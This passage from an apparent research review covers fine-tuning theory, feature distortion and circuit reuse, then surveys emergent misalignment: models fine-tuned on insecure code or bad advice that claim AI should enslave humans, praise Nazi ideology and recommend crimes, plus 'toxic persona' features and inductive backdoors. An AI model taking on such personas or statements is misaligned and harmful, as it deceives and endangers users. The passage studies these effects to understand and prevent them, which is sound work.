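| Grammar | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| Reviews | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| Reviews | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| Reviews | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| Reviews | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brings the model closer to its linear approximation, and strengths up to 10 reduce accuracy only slightly. But the distance from the linear model shrinks much less than the parameter movement does. On the reviews, a strength of 10 cut the movement by 87% but the distance by only 18%, and a weak penalty increased the distance. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also point to earlier results in which ordinary fine-tuning of language models did not always behave linearly. The linear approximation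 therefore describes heavily penalized fine-tuning of a small model better than it describes fine-tuning in general.

Curvature matters most to developers who hope to prevent side effects by choosing data with low overlap. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the idea that harmless fine-tuning should leave a model's safety training intact because its updates are at right angles to the directions that matter for safety. They found that gradient descent destroys this separation during training. They also prove that safety training concentrates in a few sharply curved directions, so an overlap computed from the pretrained Jacobians alone could be low at the start even when fine-tuning goes on to damage safety training.

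## What full fine-tuning does to pretrained features

In the earlier worked examples with frozen layers, training adjusted only the weights on top of the pretrained features. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, using only the fine-tuning examples. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can make a model more accurate on inputs like the fine-tuning data and less accurate on others, even when the pretrained features suit both.

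### Two layers that learn together

Kumar and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers. The feature extractor *B* turns an input *x* with *d* dimensions into a much smaller number *k* of features. The head *v* then combines the features into a single output:

*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*.

Pretraining supplies *B*, while *v* starts at zero or at random values, like a new classifier attached to a pretrained model. Linear probing trains only *v*. Full fine-tuning trains *v* and *B* together by gradient descent on the squared error.

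For one training example with label *y*, a small step changes *B* by an amount proportional to

(*y* − *v*ᵀ*Bx*) *v* *x*ᵀ,

which is the error times the head times the input. Now take a new input *u* at right angles to every training input. The change to its features contains the product *x*ᵀ*u*, which is zero, so the features of *u* stay exactly as pretraining left them, however long the training lasts. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head adapts to the changed versions. But the same head also has to process *u*, whose features have not changed. This mismatch is feature distortion.

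### A case in two dimensions

Suppose the correct output is always 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, so the true weights are (2, 2). Pretraining supplied one feature, *x*₁ + *x*₂, with weights (*b*₁, *b*₂) = (1, 1). This feature is ideal because doubling it gives the right answer for every input. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 2.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns a head weight of 2. The network's overall weights are then (2, 2), which is correct everywhere.

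Full fine-tuning from a head of 0 goes differently:

1. The output for the training input is *vb*₁, so the error is *e* = 2 − *vb*₁.
2. Gradient descent changes *v* at a rate proportional to *eb*₁, and *b*₁ at a rate proportional to *ev*. It never changes *b*₂, because the training input is 0 in that dimension.
3. As a result, *b*₁² and *v*² grow at the same rate, and *b*₁² − *v*² keeps its starting value of 1.
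4. Training ends when *vb*₁ = 2. Substituting *b*₁² = *v*² + 1 gives *v*⁴ + *v*² = 4, so *v* ≈ 1.25 and *b*₁ ≈ 1.60.

The overall weights are now (*vb*₁, *vb*₂) = (2, 1.25). The network answers the training example correctly but gives 1.25 instead of 2 for the input (0, 1). Because *b*₁ also grew to fit the label, the head *v* stopped growing before it was large enough for the other dimension. Stopping the training sooner would not help, because the output for (0, 1) equals *v*, which only rises from 0 to 1.25 during training.

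The result depends on the starting head:

| Starting head | Final head | Final *b*₁ | Overall weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | (2, 1.25) |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | (2, 1.41) |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | (2, 2.00) |
| 3 | 2.91 | 0.69 | (2, 2.91) |

If the head starts at 2, the value that linear probing finds, there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact.

The advantage of probing also depends on good pretraining. With a pretrained feature of (1, 2), probing would give the weights (2, 4), while full fine-tuning from 0 would give (2, 2.5), which is much closer to the true weights. The errors from pretraining and fine-tuning happen to cancel in this case. With a pretrained feature of (1, 0.5), they would add up, and probing would again be more accurate.

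### What the theorem assumes

The general result, Theorem 3.3, gives a minimum for the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues assume that one set of *k* features, combined by a true head *v*⋆, gives the right answer both in and out of distribution. The pretrained features differ from these by at most ε, ignoring rotations. The training inputs span fewer than *d* − *k* dimensions, while the out-of-distribution inputs vary in every dimension, which is what "large shift" means here. (The two-dimensional case is slightly too small to meet the condition on dimensions, but the mechanism is the same.) With *w*⋆ for the true overall weights, the following holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

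√(out-of-distribution error) ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √*k*) × min(φ, φ²/‖*w*⋆‖) / (1 + ‖*w*⋆‖)² − ε ].

Here σ is the average squared size of the out-of-distribution inputs in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ compares the directions that the pretrained features respond to with the directions missing from the training data. If the training data fully cover even one direction that the features respond to, cos θ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The quantity φ² = |(*v*₀ᵀ*v*⋆)² − (*v*⋆ᵀ*v*⋆)²| measures the distance between the starting head *v*₀ and the true head *v*⋆, and is usually large for a random head.

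In the proof, features outside the span of the training data never change, so the head must come close to *v*⋆ to handle them. But the head and the features change by linked amounts, as *v* and *b*₁ did in step 3. If the head moves far enough to reach *v*⋆, the features of the training inputs also change a lot, and the network gets those inputs wrong.

The theorem subtracts ε from the guaranteed error, so worse pretraining lowers it. The subtraction allows for the kind of cancellation in the example with the feature (1, 2). Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely in practice, though they could not exclude it. The theorem guarantees an error in at least one unseen direction, but not in all of them.

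As the pretrained features approach perfection, the ratio of probing's out-of-distribution error to full fine-tuning's approaches zero. But whenever the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error, because it can adjust the features until a head fits the training data exactly, while no head on frozen features can.

### Ten shifted test sets

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on pretrained image classifiers with ten pairs of training and test sets. In one pair, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. In another, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

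| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches to other kinds of picture (DomainNet) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, new continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| New subtypes of familiar animals (Living-17) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, two collections of small photographs | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
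| Average of all ten shifted tests | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average in distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted tests. Most of its average lead came from DomainNet and two ImageNet variants, where it led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven, it led by about one point on average. DomainNet was also the only case where full fine-tuning did worse in distribution. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because its training set was small.

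The difference remained even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point. Full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, and probing averaged 67.1%.

The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. In-distribution features moved further, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of wholly unfamiliar inputs do not move at all. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) found no significant difference between the two distances when fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and on DomainNet the features of out-of-distribution images moved further. A deep network computes the features of all images with the same nonlinear layers, so training on some images also affects the features of others. Features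 that move equally far can still become mismatched if they move in different directions, which a comparison of distances can't detect.

### Probing first

Kumar and colleagues propose training the head alone and then fine-tuning the whole network from that head. Compared with full fine-tuning, this raised average accuracy on the shifted tests by almost 10 points and slightly improved in-distribution accuracy. On Living-17, the features moved about a twentieth as far as they did under full fine-tuning. The extra step takes little compute because the features are frozen while the head trains.

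They prove that this procedure keeps the out-of-distribution error at zero throughout fine-tuning if the pretrained features are perfect, whereas the error never reaches zero from a random start. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

Full fine-tuning alone is better than probing when the new data closely resembles the original data or the pretrained features are poor. It scored almost 10 points higher on CIFAR-10.1 and slightly higher on ImageNetV2, two datasets built to closely imitate the original data. It also did better on Living-17 when the researchers started from an older pretrained model with worse features, scoring 71% against 66% on the new animal subtypes. Probing followed by fine-tuning was the best of the three methods on CIFAR-10.1. On the satellite images from North America, however, it scored 51.8% against 56.5% for full fine-tuning, perhaps because the pretrained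 features suited that task poorly.

Some change in the features may therefore be useful. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) recommends stopping the probing stage before the head has converged. If the head already fits the examples, the remaining error is too small to change the features much, which helps only if the pretrained features were close to ideal.

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, measured properties besides accuracy, including calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and resistance to corrupted images. Probing followed by fine-tuning had the best average rank but was not best on every measure. On CIFAR-10, which required the largest change in the features, full fine-tuning classified 74% of corrupted images correctly, compared with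 69% for either alternative. It also detected images of unrelated kinds perfectly, while the others were moderately better than guessing.

### Frozen features and shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues also tested competing features directly. They joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples (a 2 for a bird, for instance). At test time they used photographs from STL with random digits, so a model that relied only on the digit would score about 10%.

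| Method | Digit matched 95% | Digit matched 99% | Digit matched 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 18% | 12% | 11% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60% | 36% | 27% |
| Linear probing | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 84% | 78% | 75% |

In the last column, the digit and the photograph fit the labels equally well. An untrained network learned to use the digit, but a linear head on features pretrained on ordinary photographs mostly used the photograph, so pretraining reversed the architecture's usual preference. Full fine-tuning of the same pretrained model removed most of that benefit. A developer who wants to keep a preference that came from pretraining therefore has a reason to limit how far the features change. Even with full fine-tuning, a few training examples with mismatched digits helped a good deal, as counterexamples did in the grammar tasks of Lovering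 and colleagues.

Probing first can also preserve an unwanted reliance on the easy feature. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if the initial head uses that feature and fits the labels well, later fine-tuning may have no gradient towards the difficult one. They tried several ways of making the probing stage harder, such as perturbing the features in the directions that most affected the predictions. These methods improved accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary probing and fine-tuning, but the gains on real datasets were smaller and less consistent.

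### Language models and their output layers

In the theorem, the distortion comes mainly from a random head, which language models usually don't have. A developer who fine-tunes a chatbot keeps the layer that turns activations into next-word probabilities, because the model still predicts words. If that layer already suits the new task, fine-tuning should distort the features less. But a head that is only close to the right one can still lead to distortion. In the two-dimensional case, starting at 1 or 3 gave the wrong weight for the unseen direction. The pretrained model usually won't fit the new task exactly, because there would be no reason to fine-tune a model that already produced the desired text.

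*Lipsum-FT* provides the nearest comparison. It fine-tuned CLIP with a head set to zero, one from linear probing, and one that CLIP's text encoder produced from the class names. Like a language model's output layer, the last head comes from pretraining. The choice of head affected the results considerably, but the features still changed on both familiar and shifted images, so a pretrained head evidently doesn't keep them fixed.

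*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extended the analysis to transformers, using a linear approximation around the starting weights similar to the one that describes spillover. Under this approximation, the change in the features is proportional to the head's weights *V* and to the error on the training examples. The resulting change in the outputs contains *V* twice, because the head scales both the training signal that changes the features and the effect of that change on the outputs. If the head is ten times as large, the features need to move only a tenth as far to produce the same change in output.

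So a head trained by probing protects the features because it leaves less error and because it is large. The effect of head size also appears in the two-dimensional case. Starting heads of 1 and 3 both begin with an error of size 1, but *b*₁ moves by 0.41 with the smaller head and 0.31 with the larger.

Tomihari and Sato checked this with RoBERTa on thirteen text classification datasets. On one task, judging whether one sentence implies another, probing increased the size of the head from 0.78 to 31. LoRA then moved the features by an average distance of 4.6, compared with 10.6 when it started from an untrained head. Artificially enlarging the head reduced these changes further. The large head also made the model overconfident, but dividing the outputs by a suitable constant after training mostly corrected this.

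They also prove that, in the linear model, LoRA and full fine-tuning change the features in approximately the same pattern, up to a constant factor. So low rank does not by itself prevent distortion, although a small constant can keep the distortion slight.

If the head is exactly zero, the approximation predicts no change in the features, but in the two-dimensional case the head grew and *b*₁ grew with it. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that a linear approximation over one pass through the data may not describe all of training. Their results show that the mechanism can operate in a transformer, but because all their tasks used a new classification head, we can't tell from them how strongly it operates in a language model that keeps its output layer.

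The training method may matter as much as the head. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model on example answers, with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced highly specialized features that then stayed stable. Reinforcement learning changed the features more gradually, largely preserved the base model's representations, and generalized better to other tasks. To test whether particular features were responsible for the better generalization, the researchers disabled a small set of them, which made the reinforcement-trained model worse. Amplifying the same features in the base model improved it, even on tasks outside the training data.

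### Old abilities under a thin layer of new behaviour

Fine-tuning could leave most pretrained features in place even when it distorts some. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small transformers whose abilities they could control. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model on several tasks, including counting letters in strings from an artificial grammar. Most of the counting questions were about the letter *a*, and 0.1%, 10% or 30% were about *b*.

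Every model was then fine-tuned to count *b*. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*, so a model could also get these strings right by counting *a* and adding one. Models that had rarely been trained to count *b* in pretraining did well only on test strings with this pattern. Models with more of that training also did well on other strings, provided that at least some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. The fine-tuning data were the same for both groups, so this is further evidence that pretraining affects which rule a model learns. However, with a higher learning rate and some fine-tuning strings that broke the pattern, even the models with less of that training could learn to count *b*.

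Jain and colleagues then examined the models that had adopted the shortcut. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a* and damaged the new behaviour. They could also still recover the number of *a*'s from the intermediate layers with a linear probe. They call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small transformation on top of an existing ability, in this case "add one". In a separate experiment, they built a transformer with a known counting program in its weights, and it still attended to the original letter after gentle fine-tuning.

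They also fine-tuned the models back towards the original task. Models whose pretraining often included counting *b* recovered the ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models whose pretraining rarely included counting *b* took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had been pretrained to count *b* and had to learn to count *a*. This difference is modest, but the comparison model also needed a higher learning rate.

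In a test with more natural text, Jain and colleagues pretrained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, to write stories with particular elements. They then fine-tuned the models to leave out plot twists, and finally retrained them to write twists again. After the most effective method of removing twists, 12% of stories still had one. Thirty steps of retraining at the higher of two learning rates raised that to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps, though it caught up by 3,000 steps. Fine-tuning had suppressed the ability to write twists without erasing it, and the same might happen when a developer trains a model not to produce harmful text.

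These conclusions apply to fine-tuning at learning rates well below those used in pretraining. At a higher rate, the probes sometimes recovered less of the original information, and the attention patterns in the built transformer could change when the shortcut was unavailable.

### The same circuit, with better signals

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham et al., 2024) examines the language model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read sentences such as "The apple is in Box F" and then had to report the contents of one of seven boxes. Two of the versions had been fine-tuned on arithmetic and had improved at this task without being trained on it.

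Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The researchers identified the 72 heads that Llama-7B relied on, switched off all the others by replacing their outputs with averages, and checked how well the 72 did alone.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
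| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same size scored close to zero. The 72 attention heads therefore still carried most of the ability after fine-tuning, whether or not the developers had used LoRA. In the two arithmetic models, the same circuit did better than the whole of Llama-7B, but it didn't account for the models' full accuracy. When Prakash and colleagues searched for each arithmetic model's own circuit, they found about 175 attention heads, including most of the original 72.

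The researchers also worked out what each part does. Some attention heads locate the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to retrieve the object's name. Each group had the same function in all four models. To find where the improvement came from, the researchers copied activations from an arithmetic model into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the outputs of the final group alone raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. The base model could also use the copied activations, so fine-tuning had not much changed how the information is represented.

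Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task. The base model could already do it fairly well, so fine-tuning had an existing mechanism to improve. Their circuits also contained only attention heads. The layers between the heads stayed active in every test, so important changes there could have gone unnoticed.

### A signal that acquires a new use

Models fine-tuned to reason at length often backtrack, writing something like "Wait" and trying another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this behaviour in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, which lacked the behaviour, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it fine-tuned for reasoning.

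They gave both models the same 300 reasoning texts, written by the fine-tuned model. For each model, they averaged the tenth-layer activations about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the average over all the sentences. They then added the resulting direction to a model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering.

The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction. The two were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. Apparently, the base model already had the signal and fine-tuning connected it to a new response. The direction didn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait", and it worked much better than random noise or the average activation.

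This explains only part of backtracking. The direction is active in much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals act together, and they describe the result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model.

### When distortion and reuse go together

Fine-tuning can both reuse and distort a pretrained feature, as the two-dimensional case shows. There, fine-tuning changed the feature from (1, 1) to (1.60, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.97, so a researcher comparing them would rightly conclude that the network had reused its old feature. But the new feature is 38% too low on the unseen input (0, 1), because its two parts no longer have the right relative strength.

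The two accounts are compatible whenever fine-tuning keeps a feature and either strengthens it or connects it to a new output, mainly for inputs like the training examples. Prakash and colleagues tested all their models on the same kind of sentence about boxes, so they would not have seen whether the improved circuit had become less reliable on other inputs. Jain and colleagues did test other inputs, and found that their shortcut models generalized badly because they reused the old ability to count *a* and failed on strings where adding one to that count gave the wrong answer.

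Some changes in a representation are harmless. In the model of Kumar and colleagues, rotating all the features has no effect on the outputs if the head rotates with them. Something similar may happen in language models, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes carry over from base models to distilled ones. In language models for chemistry, *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning changed the representations less than pretraining had, and mostly in the upper layers. The representations of the molecular structures most relevant to the new task changed the most, and a simple count of surviving features would understate this.

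The accounts do conflict when fine-tuning replaces a feature or builds a substitute that works only on the training examples. Yang and Park found signs of this in their city models that generalized poorly. Many of these models could no longer learn the task when regularization slowed changes to their representations. Reasoning training may also do more than form new connections to existing signals. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) modelled how activations change during a chain of reasoning, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and concluded that fine-tuning reorganizes this process globally. Yet transplanting the fine-tuned dynamics into base models improved their performance on difficult problems, so the base models must already have had much of what the new process needed.

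## Language models that change broadly after narrow fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment is harmful behavior that extends beyond the subject of a model's fine-tuning data. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws may start giving harmful answers on very different subjects. The fine-tuning examples contain nothing about those subjects, so the harmful answers must come from how the model generalizes.

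### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which the team first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on responses to 6,000 requests for help with code. Each response was only code, with a security vulnerability and no comment warning the user about it. As expected, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. But it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and recommended crimes.

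The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. Another model graded every answer for harm and coherence, and incoherent answers did not count. The rate depended a good deal on which questions were selected. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it was 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions.

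Betley and colleagues compared this model with three kinds of control, none of which became misaligned in a similar way. The first was trained on secure code, and the second on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. The third control is the most informative because the code is the same, but in the original data the assistant gives it to a user who doesn't expect it to be flawed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code. The second control shows that the effect is not just a loss of safety training, since those models complied with harmful requests without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models mostly still refused them.

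The size of the effect depends on the model and the form of the question. Weaker models hardly showed it, while GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. Asking for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, raised the rate. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models on number sequences that GPT-4o had written under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned". They removed the instruction before fine-tuning, but the numbers still often included 666 and 911. These models gave misaligned answers mostly when the questions were laid out like the training examples.

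Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover quickly with a little good data, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. Nadaf points out that the difference in length came from the safe answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated themselves. The result about length therefore weakens claims about recovery more than it weakens the evidence that misalignment occurs.

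### Old names for birds

The same kind of generalization can occur without harmful data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives an obsolete nineteenth-century name. Afterwards the model often behaved as if it were living in that century. Its answers included that the United States had 38 states and that the electrical telegraph was a major recent invention. Fine-tuning on German names for cities that are now in Poland or Czechia similarly produced answers that seemed to come from Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s.

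In both the code and the bird experiments, the examples fit a narrow rule and a broad one:

| Fine-tuning examples | Narrow rule | Broad rule | A question on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code without a warning | Write insecure code | Act against people's interests | What would you do as ruler of the world? |
| Old names for birds | Use old names for birds | Answer as if in the nineteenth century | How many states does the US have? |

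As with the cat sentences, more examples of the same kind would not separate the two rules.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain the model's choice with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | data) ∝ P(data | rule) × P(rule).

The first factor on the right is the probability of the training answers if the model follows the rule, and the second is how strongly the model favoured the rule before fine-tuning. Suppose an ordinary modern assistant would give an old bird name one time in a hundred. The probability that it would do so in all 208 examples is 0.01²⁰⁸, or 10⁻⁴¹⁶, so the data almost rule out this persona. A nineteenth-century persona makes the same answers far more likely. But a persona that is old-fashioned only about birds makes them just as likely as the nineteenth-century one does, so the data leave the ratio of the narrow rule's probability to the broad rule's unchanged.

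Pretraining could explain that initial ratio. GPT-4.1 was trained on many texts with nineteenth-century speakers, and probably on none with a speaker who sounds old-fashioned only when naming birds. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that the model therefore uses more of its representation for the general persona. They fine-tuned with LoRA on few examples, which probably changed the available representations very little. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues, who found that narrow forms of misalignment needed larger parameter changes than broad ones to reach the same training performance.

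The Bayesian account can also explain the educational control. If the user asks for insecure code, an ordinary helpful assistant would write it, so the data don't favor a malicious one. But the researchers call part of their explanation speculative, and they developed it after seeing the results. They also didn't measure how many bits a probe would need for either rule. The experiments are structured like the earlier tests of extractability, but they don't test extractability directly.

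### Features for misaligned characters

If pretraining supplied the broad rule, the model's activations should contain some trace of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for one in GPT-4o. They first produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. It also occurred in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the effect doesn't depend on that training. Reinforcement learning also produced it in the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. Because a reward is only a single number, Wang and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

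They searched for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then proceeded in four steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 questions and measured how much each feature's average activation had risen.
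2. They kept about 1,000 features with large increases.
3. They steered the original model towards each one to see whether this caused misalignment, and the misaligned models away from it to see whether this removed it.
4. They read the texts that activated the most effective features.

The strongest of the ten features that stood out was one Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature. It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining-style documents and, in chats, on prompts that assign the model a role to try to get around its safety training. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. Several other features were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

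One explanation is that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas that make those answers more likely. These personas also govern behaviour on other subjects, so the change spreads. Some of the reasoning models' written reasoning included references to such a persona, for instance a "bad boy persona".

The labels need some caution because, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns, even random directions can receive convincing descriptions. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show what a feature does. They also suggest that a single evil character is too simple an explanation. Blatantly bad advice mainly activated features for sarcasm, while subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

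In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same domain, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. From the features that changed most, they chose about 30 per model based on the features' descriptions, and 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering. Steering with the strongest feature, in the largest Gemma model, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that changed most almost never caused misalignment. However, the size of a feature's increase did not predict how well it worked for steering, so finding the features that changed most is not enough to identify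 the cause.

### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues picked their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. Nadaf first extracted a persona representation from the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then tested whether fine-tuning used it.

To extract the directions, Nadaf first has the model write an answer under a neutral instruction. The model then reads that answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the answer is the same both times, any difference in its activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. From many such differences, Nadaf computed four main directions for each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sport). Each domain's directions span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations.

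The persona subspaces from different domains overlapped with an average score of 0.513, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Two random subspaces would be expected to score 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, but that is a low baseline. Subspaces for writing style, built in the same way, overlapped even more across domains (0.801). The shared core of the persona subspaces overlapped only 0.182 with the core for style, which is better evidence that the persona subspace is distinct.

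Nadaf next examined the very first step of fine-tuning. For a set of unrelated questions, each with one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, the margin is

*M* = average log *p*(misaligned answer) − average log *p*(aligned answer).

The gradient of the margin *M* shows which weight changes would favour the misaligned answers, and its inner product with the first training step shows whether that step moves the weights in that direction. In 69% of 75 groups of questions, the first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version did. This is some evidence that the model distinguishes the two intentions before fine-tuning changes its weights.

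But the difference was only about 7% as large as the effect that both datasets shared. The first training step pointed slightly more strongly towards misalignment on harmless chat than on insecure code, and more strongly still on insecure code with its prompts and answers scrambled. Most of the initial movement towards misalignment therefore has nothing to do with bad intent, and Nadaf does not explain it.

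### Removing the subspace and adding it

The main experiment removes the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*.

This removes the part of *h* that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Nadaf also tried the opposite, adding the persona direction to the original model, which had not been fine-tuned.

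| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace during fine-tuning | 27.7% falls to 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from the weight gradient instead | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |
| Remove it only after fine-tuning, as the model writes | Falls by about 36% of its value | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model | Rises with strength from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction |

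The first and last rows together are stronger evidence than a correlation between persona features and misalignment would be, because Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance and random directions did not have the same effect. Developers can take a warning from the second row, where preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions did nothing, presumably because other weight changes can still produce activity in the subspace. The experiments with the two projections also trained different sets of weights, so the comparison between them is not exact.

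The random control matches the persona subspace in dimension but not in how much of the model's activations lies in it. Deleting four directions that the model uses heavily could do more damage than deleting four that it hardly uses. However, the answers became more coherent, which is evidence against general damage. The persona subspace also overlapped considerably with a direction that represents the model's usual assistant role, but removing that overlap first didn't change the result.

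The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour, which is a more serious problem. The model's score for giving bad advice in its training domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required it to stay within five percentage points of the original. The projection may have removed something specific to misalignment, or the model's ability to represent any bad character. In either case, it didn't separate the narrow rule from the broad one, since the model learned neither.

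The educational contrast also did not reappear in the model's answers. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on each dataset and sampled 400 answers per run. Between 1.8% and 5.2% were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-4o. The difference in intent showed up only in the gradients. All the results come from this one model and from LoRA fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the subspace plays the same part in a larger model, where the contrast is clear.

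### How far back the personas go

Nadaf's starting model had already been instruction-tuned, which could have created or sharpened the subspace. The experiments show that the subspace existed before the bad fine-tuning, but not that it came from pretraining.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no training as an assistant, on insecure code. The fine-tuned model replied to every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a template for a web application. It then gave misaligned answers at a higher rate than the instruction-trained version. Some of these answers are hard to classify. For example, a script that displays "join my cult" is insecure code as well as a strange thing to tell a user. Still, the result makes it unlikely that emergent misalignment needs assistant training.

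Personas can form very early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At each one, they compared the model's activations while it wrote about a harmful character and about a harmless one, and used the average difference as a direction for "evil". They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant still shifted its behaviour.

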